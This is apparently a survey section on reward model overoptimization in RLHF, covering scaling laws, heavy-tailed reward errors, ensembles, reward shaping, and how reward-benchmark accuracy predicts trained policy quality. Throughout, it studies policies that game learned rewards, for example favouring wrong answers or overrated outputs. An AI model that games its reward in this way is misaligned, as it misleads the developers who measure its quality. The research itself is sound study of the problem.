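Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their simulated judge. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, trained every reward model on the same 90,000 comparisons and varied only the reward model's size. As they optimized harder, the proxy reward kept rising while the judge's score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the judge's score, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

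$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

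In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. A larger reward model therefore helps mainly by delaying the decline. Setting the slope of the second formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$. Suppose two reward models share an $\alpha$ of 0.6, with a $\beta$ of 0.3 for the smaller and 0.2 for the larger (made-up values that keep the arithmetic simple):

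| KL divergence | Gain with the smaller reward model | Gain with the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7.4 | 0.82 (peak) | 1.09 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 (peak) |

A developer who stopped training at a divergence of 1 would see no difference between the smaller and larger reward models. By a divergence of 55, training against the smaller model has lost all its earlier gains, while training against the larger one has reached its best result.

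More training data also raised the judge's score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, which gives some support for judging reward models on held-out comparisons.

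One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, but from 100 it chose one about a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, whereas the judge scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the reward model chose one about a pothole, and the judge also made a mistake, scoring that answer at 0.55, above the sponge.

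Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the judge's score mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the errors were just normally distributed noise, the judge's score would never fall.

### What later experiments confirm and revise

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

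Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. The $\log M$ appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ answers is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit by less than 40%.

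To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest judge score over all values of N up to 8,192. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fits about as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. The theory also assumes that a reward model learns nothing about answers outside its comparisons, but real ones generalize, which can help or hurt. The experiments reweighted or selected fixed samples instead of training a policy.

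Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's newer answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. For the smaller reward model in the table, three rounds would raise the gain at a divergence of 55 from zero to 2.4. That estimate looks far too optimistic, because it assumes that each new round is as easy as the first. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining reduces overoptimization, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

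The effect of the policy's size is less settled. In experiments from 2022, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with the same reasoning reward model. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended around step 460. Both findings could be true, since a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Larger reward models still helped. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, its peak rating rose from 1488 to 1549 to 1719 as the verdict-only reward model grew from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters.

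### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a bad answer makes up one in 1,000 answers in a reward model's test data. It deserves a score of 0 but gets 1, and every other answer correctly gets 0.5. The average error is only 0.001, yet a policy optimized without a KL penalty will end up giving the bad answer every time.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A policy that starts out giving the bad answer 0.1% of the time ends up giving it 13% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 96% with $\lambda = 0.05$.

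The theorem by Fluri and colleagues generalizes this example. It assumes only that the average error on the data distribution is below some level and that the optimizer finds the best policy for the learned reward. They also prove that a low enough error ensures low regret, but this guarantee is hard to use in practice. In the example, the average error would have to be well below 0.001. Harmful answers from real policies can be far rarer than one in 1,000, which would require an even lower error.

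The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, those policies are hardly better than the starting policy.

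For example, suppose the original policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and a new policy does so with probability $10/t$. Answers above $t$ score $2t$ on average, so the average reward rises by about 20. With $t$ = 1,000, answers that the original policy gives one time in a million make up 1% of the new policy's answers, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. With $t$ = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.00015. If the original policy scored above $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 for both values of $t$.

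This result holds whether or not the error is independent of true quality. The reassuring converse assumes independence. If error and quality are also both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real reward errors probably violate independence. They also point out that the result shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and that training may find other policies.

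Tests on two public reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Starling-7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, since no score can then be extreme enough to cause it.

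Best-of-N can fail with perfectly ordinary errors if wrong answers have more widely spread scores than right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the N at which the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one. For normally distributed scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ (for correct and wrong answers), it is

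$$\log N^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model then ranks 87% of right-wrong pairs correctly, and wrong answers catch up at an N of about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 2 only lowers accuracy to 81%, but wrong answers then catch up at an N of about 7.

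Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for such failures in real data. With N = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so they checked whether answers near the top were correct more often than average. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. The other six were all in code generation. Choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a success rate 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing one at random. Nemotron-340B, a far larger reward model, did 7.6 points worse than random.

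In one simulation, best-of-N eventually did harm even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. On real data, however, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting N would help almost as well as a check on the top scores did (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the reward models that failed here were poor overall, although a model can in theory be accurate overall and wrong among the top scores. The spread of the top scores did not predict where limiting N would help, which is a difficulty for methods such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) that adjust selection using only the shape of the score distribution.

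### Telling excellent answers from great ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy among the best answers decides how well training turns out. They assume that the initial policy's answers are spread evenly over true quality from 0 to 1, and that the proxy reward is a rearrangement of the true scores. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. If answers with a proxy score of $u$ have true quality $q(u)$, the trained policy's win rate (its chance of beating a random answer from the initial policy) is

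$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\, du}$$

The exponential weight favours the top more and more as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.1$, answers in the top tenth by proxy score receive 63% of the weight, and with $\lambda = 0.03$ they receive 96%. The KL divergence depends only on $\lambda$, so different reward models are easy to compare. Evaluating the formula for a perfect reward model and for two with opposite faults gives these win rates:

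| KL divergence | Perfect order | Top tenth reversed | Bottom nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The reward model that reverses the top tenth ranks 99% of pairs correctly, and the one that reverses everything else ranks only 19% correctly. At low divergence, the more accurate model trains a much better policy. By a divergence of 2.5, the level of best-of-32, its policy is worse than the other model's, and its win rate slowly declines after that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the top 10% correctly is nearly enough at moderate divergence, and that ranking the top 40% correctly gives close to optimal results even in the worst case.

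The example also shows a limit of the argument. Reversing the order of the top tenth of answers lowers the win rate by at most a tenth, because the policy still chooses an answer from that group. Performance can collapse only if the reward model ranks poor answers above good ones, and ordinary accuracy measures comparisons between those two groups.

Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt, to better distinguish among the strongest answers. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric, then compared two strong answers to the same prompt and added criteria that told them apart. For one medical prompt with two tied answers, it added a requirement to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked answers against the criteria during training. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base,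 trained with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts or 1,147 finance prompts. GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger finished model.

The "good" answers used to refine the rubrics came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse set came from several strong models. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B (high quality) and from the untrained policy (low quality).

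| Rubric | Accuracy, high-quality pairs | Accuracy, low-quality pairs | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

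Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy at the top and slightly lower accuracy at the bottom, and it trained the better policy. But the gap at the top is only 3.6 points on 1,000 prompts, which is less than two standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent. The last two rows show the opposite pattern, with the best policy coming from the rubrics that had slightly lower accuracy at the top and higher accuracy at the bottom.

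GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by medical experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on those refined with a single pair peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined repeatedly with diverse answers declined much later.

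### Giving up discrimination for safety

A reward model can only get better at distinguishing among the best answers if it has excellent answers to learn from, and these are scarce. The alternative is to limit how much the policy can gain from scores that may be wrong.

The simplest way to limit overoptimization is to stop training early. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It halted progress sooner but did not improve the judge's score at a given KL divergence. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward is still rising when the judge's score peaks.

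Another approach is to combine several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. It scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N up to 12,500, both methods eliminated overoptimization. They improved the final judge score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A plain average still overoptimized with the noisy labels, because one badly mistaken copy can raise it. With PPO and noisy labels, the ensemble needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, which did not noticeably reduce the final quality. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced it.

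An ensemble can catch only the errors on which its members disagree. Members trained on the same data may all reward the same bad behavior, and later work on ensembles found that such shared errors persist.

Squashing the scores limits the damage even when every reward model makes the same mistake. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through the sigmoid function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The order of the answers, and therefore accuracy, does not change, but the reward variance among high-scoring answers falls, so learning slows down where the scores are least reliable.

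They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
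| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Training on the unmodified reward had destroyed the policy by the end of the epoch, so the table mostly shows which methods prevent a collapse. It does not show that squashing beats training on the unmodified reward and stopping at the policy's peak. Clipping may have failed because its limit follows a running average of the scores, which rises as the policy exploits the reward model.

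The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that its main benefit is to stabilize the extra network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which GRPO does not have. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens the differences that the sigmoid had compressed.

A cap discards information, so it helps only if the scores above it are more misleading than informative. In the earlier example of the overrated answer, capping all scores at 0.6 would leave that answer at 0.7% with $\lambda = 0.05$, instead of 96%. But a truly excellent answer could not score above 0.6 either. The even-spread model behind *Chasing the Tail* gives a rough rule. If the top tenth of answers all receive the same score, a heavily optimized policy chooses among them at random and its win rate approaches 0.95. The win rate would approach 1 if those answers were ranked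 correctly, and 0.90 if their order were reversed. So under heavy optimization, a cap helps if the reward model ranks pairs of answers above it worse than chance, and lowers quality if it ranks them better than chance. The same reward model can rank such pairs better than chance early in training and worse than chance later, when the policy's top answers are of a new kind.

Squashing does not affect best-of-N, but limiting N serves the same purpose. Gui and colleagues chose the limit on half of the data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with unreliable top scores, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with N = 32. The average gain across all 65 combinations was 0.85 points.

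## Comparisons of many reward models under one training recipe

Many developers choose a reward model from a public leaderboard, where the candidates differ in size, architecture and training data. Researchers can test whether the leaderboard helps with this choice by training the same initial policy under a fixed recipe, using a different public reward model in each run, and comparing the trained policies' performance with the reward models' benchmark scores.

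A team led by Lambert released the first widely used leaderboard, RewardBench, in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Some of these pair correct code with buggy code. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

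Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead of a simulated judge. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. Before this training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

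Frick and colleagues put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, including some on untrained models for comparison. The table also shows each reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website.

| Reward model | Accuracy on earlier votes | Arena score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
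|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
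| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The top and bottom policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the top policy's answer about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement over the untrained policy, which scored 1178. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, with intervals that do not overlap, and the policy trained with the largest reward model scored lowest.

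Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena score better than any other single metric that Frick and colleagues tried. They report a headline correlation of 0.77. (The overall accuracies in the table give 0.71, so the headline figure probably comes from a different grouping of the prompts.) The correlation was highest, at about 0.80, when they judged each reward model mainly by the prompt categories where it did worst. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. RewardBench scores, however, correlated negatively with the results for the same nine reward models.

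These results partly contradict the sceptical reading of the simulated-judge experiments. With real people as judges and a policy of 8 billion parameters, accuracy predicted the trained policy's quality, and did so better than more elaborate metrics. One of those metrics, also tested by Frick and colleagues, was how well each reward model ranked 20 language models when its judgements were combined over many answers. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B ranked them almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it ordered the fewest individual pairs correctly and trained one of the weakest policies. Averaging over many answers hides errors on individual ones, and DPO learns from individual pairs.

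Accuracy on Arena votes predicts success on Arena partly because the same kind of people ask the questions and judge the answers in both. The votes also reflect these people's habits. A rule that always prefers the longer answer gets 59.8% of the votes right, a higher share than three of the nine reward models get. But adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting left the order of the policies almost unchanged and lowered the correlation only slightly, so these factors do not explain the main result.

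Nine reward models are too few to establish much more than that accuracy helps. With nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene models, which rank highest on both measures and which four of the paper's authors helped to build. Without them, the correlation between the accuracies and scores in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and colleagues also calculated more than 70 correlations between metrics and outcomes, and the highest of that many will tend to overestimate the true correlation.

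The choice of DPO probably also favoured accuracy. The reward model only ranked 16 answers, so a narrow spread of scores could not slow training. And because the policy wrote all its answers before training began, it could not discover new ones that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues note that an online method such as PPO may need a reward model with different properties.

### Where a better score stops helping

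Malik and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO on the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no preference training. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

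They chose this policy because stronger ones answered too many of the questions correctly. If 15 of 16 answers are right, even a poor reward model will usually select a right one, so the results give little information about reward models. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where the choice among answers matters a lot.

The PPO experiments used 17 reward models, and each policy's score is its average over nine benchmarks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on preference data that matched the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A policy trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3.

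Three other Tulu-based reward models were much worse, some because the researchers had deliberately reversed preference labels in their training data. Their RewardBench 2 scores were 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. So accuracy matters at the low end, and between benchmark scores of 22.1 and 49.8, the policy improves by 6 points, or about 0.22 per benchmark point. Continuing at that rate to 68.5, the highest benchmark score in the group, would have added another 4 points, but the policy trained with that reward model scored 59.8, slightly below the 60.2 at the start of the plateau.

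The remaining five reward models had high benchmark scores but trained poor policies. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which reward models a comparison includes. These figures are calculated from the published scores:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the one that scored 6.1 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
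| Those that scored 49.8 or more | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine on the plateau | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Under PPO, most of the positive correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality comes from one reward model so poor that no developer would consider using it. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might consider, higher scores went with worse policies. The correlation does not reverse in this way under best-of-N. Switching to RewardBench, RM-Bench or Frick and colleagues' benchmark would not have helped, because each ranks the 17 reward models much as RewardBench 2 does.

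In an earlier paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that PPO results level off. They trained Tulu 2 13B with four reward models, which had either 13 or 70 billion parameters and had learned either from UltraFeedback alone or from a larger mixture of datasets. Before training, the policy averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model prefers the policy's answers to those of a reference model.

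| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The four policies' averages differ by at most 1.2 points, although in best-of-N the best reward model gave almost twice the gain of the worst.

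Some differences between reward models don't show up in the averages. The policy trained with one 70-billion-parameter reward model stood out on a mathematics benchmark, and the policy trained with the other stood out on AlpacaEval 2. Scores on most of the 11 benchmarks changed little whichever reward model Ivison and colleagues used, and factuality scores hardly responded to preference training at all. An average over such benchmarks will vary little even if reward models differ in their effect on the abilities that training can change.

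The training prompts also affect how much a better reward model helps. When Ivison and colleagues took the PPO prompts from GSM8K's own training set, both large reward models gave significant gains, and the best policy improved from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any prompts from outside UltraFeedback, probably because it generalized poorly to them. A larger reward model's extra ability may therefore be useful only on unfamiliar prompts.

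Part of the plateau in the RewardBench 2 experiments may also come from Malik and colleagues reporting, for each reward model, the best checkpoint from several training runs. This leaves out the later part of training, when weaker reward models tend to make the policy worse. The plateau shows that many reward models can train policies to about the same peak performance, provided someone can identify the best checkpoint.

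### Reward models from another lineage

The five disappointing reward models differed from the policy in their base model or their training data. Malik and colleagues built three of them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but different organisations gave them different later training. In these three cases, the mismatch is therefore between quite closely related models.

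The comparison is fairly clean, because some of the Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models learned from the same data with the same settings:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, both datasets | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama base, both datasets (first run) | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama base, both datasets (second run) | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu base, Skywork dataset only | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

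Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones were the best for best-of-N sampling and among the worst for PPO. PPO with one of them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points from 54.1, about the same gain as with the reward model that scored 22.1 on the benchmark. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

The last row shows the effect of training data. Its reward model was trained only on Skywork data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference dataset. This reward model had a higher benchmark score than two others trained on Tulu data with the same settings (60.0 and 58.9), but the policy trained with it was about one to two points worse than the policies trained with those two. Training on both datasets removed the disadvantage.

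Malik and colleagues did not find out why lineage matters. In the best-of-N test, the Llama-based reward models ranked answers from the same untrained Tulu policy very well. The problem must therefore start once PPO moves the policy away from those answers, or come from the size of the score differences, which best-of-N ignores. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers, though nobody has tested this.

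The evidence for a general lineage rule is thin, because it comes from one policy and three reward models that share one other lineage. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve a policy from the same family, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, came third. Lineage may have mattered less because their DPO recipe stays close to the original policy's answers. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own base model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model.

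Lineage may also help explain why *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found negative correlations for RewardBench 2, because it paired public reward models with policies from several families.

### Answers that are equally good

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. Its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones.

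Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.0 and the wrong answer "brown" at 1.5. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap of 1.0 between red and green is twice the gap between green and brown. If the policy gives each answer equally often, their advantages are +0.83, −0.17 and −0.67, so policy gradient makes "green" less likely even though it is correct, and the policy eventually learns to say "red" every time. If green scored 2.9 instead, the advantages would be +0.53, +0.43 and −0.97, and both correct answers would become more likely.

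Performance on Ties depends strongly on the training data. For reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the score was 62.4 with Tulu data, 56.0 with Skywork data, and 87.6 with both. Ties scores correlated fairly weakly with best-of-N results, which is unsurprising because the seven benchmarks in that test reward a correct answer and do not measure whether the policy keeps a variety of correct answers. It is still unknown whether a high score on Ties leads to better or more varied policies after PPO.

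### Newer benchmarks that check training results

Many newer benchmarks measure reward model accuracy on other kinds of material. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists tests on long documents, mathematics, images and the preferences of individual users. Only some benchmark developers also train policies to check whether the scores predict how well those policies perform.

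The largest of these recent checks concerns cultural knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by GRPO with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the results, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. The latter implies a correlation of at least 0.77, about as high as Frick and colleagues found, and again the benchmark closely matched the intended use. Accuracy on it tracked the results even though the reward models had a variety of base models.

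*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's criteria. The best reward model reached 76% accuracy. InternLM2-7B again did better than the 20-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas.

To check the benchmark, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by PPO with six reward models, and a larger language model graded the answers against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16, compared with at most 0.14 for an older personalized benchmark. About a quarter of random orderings of six reward models would have a rank correlation of 0.37 or higher, so the result is weak evidence for the paper's description of its benchmark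 as a faithful predictor of training results. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six reward models.

These checks are small because each reward model requires its own training run. *PoEM* (2026) explores using less compute by predicting the outcome of training on a new reward from policies already trained on other rewards.

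### Why the correlations differ so much

The table compares the main experiments. The correlations for PPO in the third and fourth rows are calculated from published scores.

| Source | Policy | Method | Reward models | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 9 | Human votes | 0.77 on Arena votes, negative on RewardBench |
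| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | 113 | 7 benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | 17 | 9 benchmarks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three weakest |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | 4 | 11 benchmarks | −0.35 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Tulu 3 8B SFT | GRPO | 17 | Ratings on several tasks | Above 0.77 on its own benchmark, below 0.32 on M-RewardBench |
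| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | 6 | Grades from a language model | 0.37 (rank correlation) |

A low correlation may only mean that the reward models were nearly equally accurate. Suppose accuracy has the same effect on the policy everywhere, and the scatter around the trend is also the same. If the standard deviation of the accuracies shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its former size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

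$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

With a third of the original spread, the best-of-N correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.51. In *R-Align*, accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.366 with training results, but all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of 1.4 points, so differences within such a narrow band may be largely noise. (The RewardBench 2 plateau can't be explained this way, since it covers almost 19 points.)

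Noise in the measured results also lowers the correlation. If a share $R$ of the variance in the results reflects real differences between policies and the rest is noise, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$. Frick and colleagues collected enough votes that their intervals imply voting noise makes up about 8% of the variance in Arena scores, which would lower a correlation by only 4%. But they trained one policy for each reward model, so the intervals do not include random variation between training runs.

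Noise may explain all the variation in policy scores among the nine reward models on the RewardBench 2 plateau, which would leave no real differences for a benchmark to predict. Two of the nine have identical published settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point gap is two thirds of the range across all nine.

The training method itself has a large effect. Accuracy determines less of the outcome in PPO than in best-of-N, because PPO results also depend on the size of score differences, how the policy's answers change, and settings such as the KL coefficient. Wen and colleagues found the same contrast with a simulated judge.

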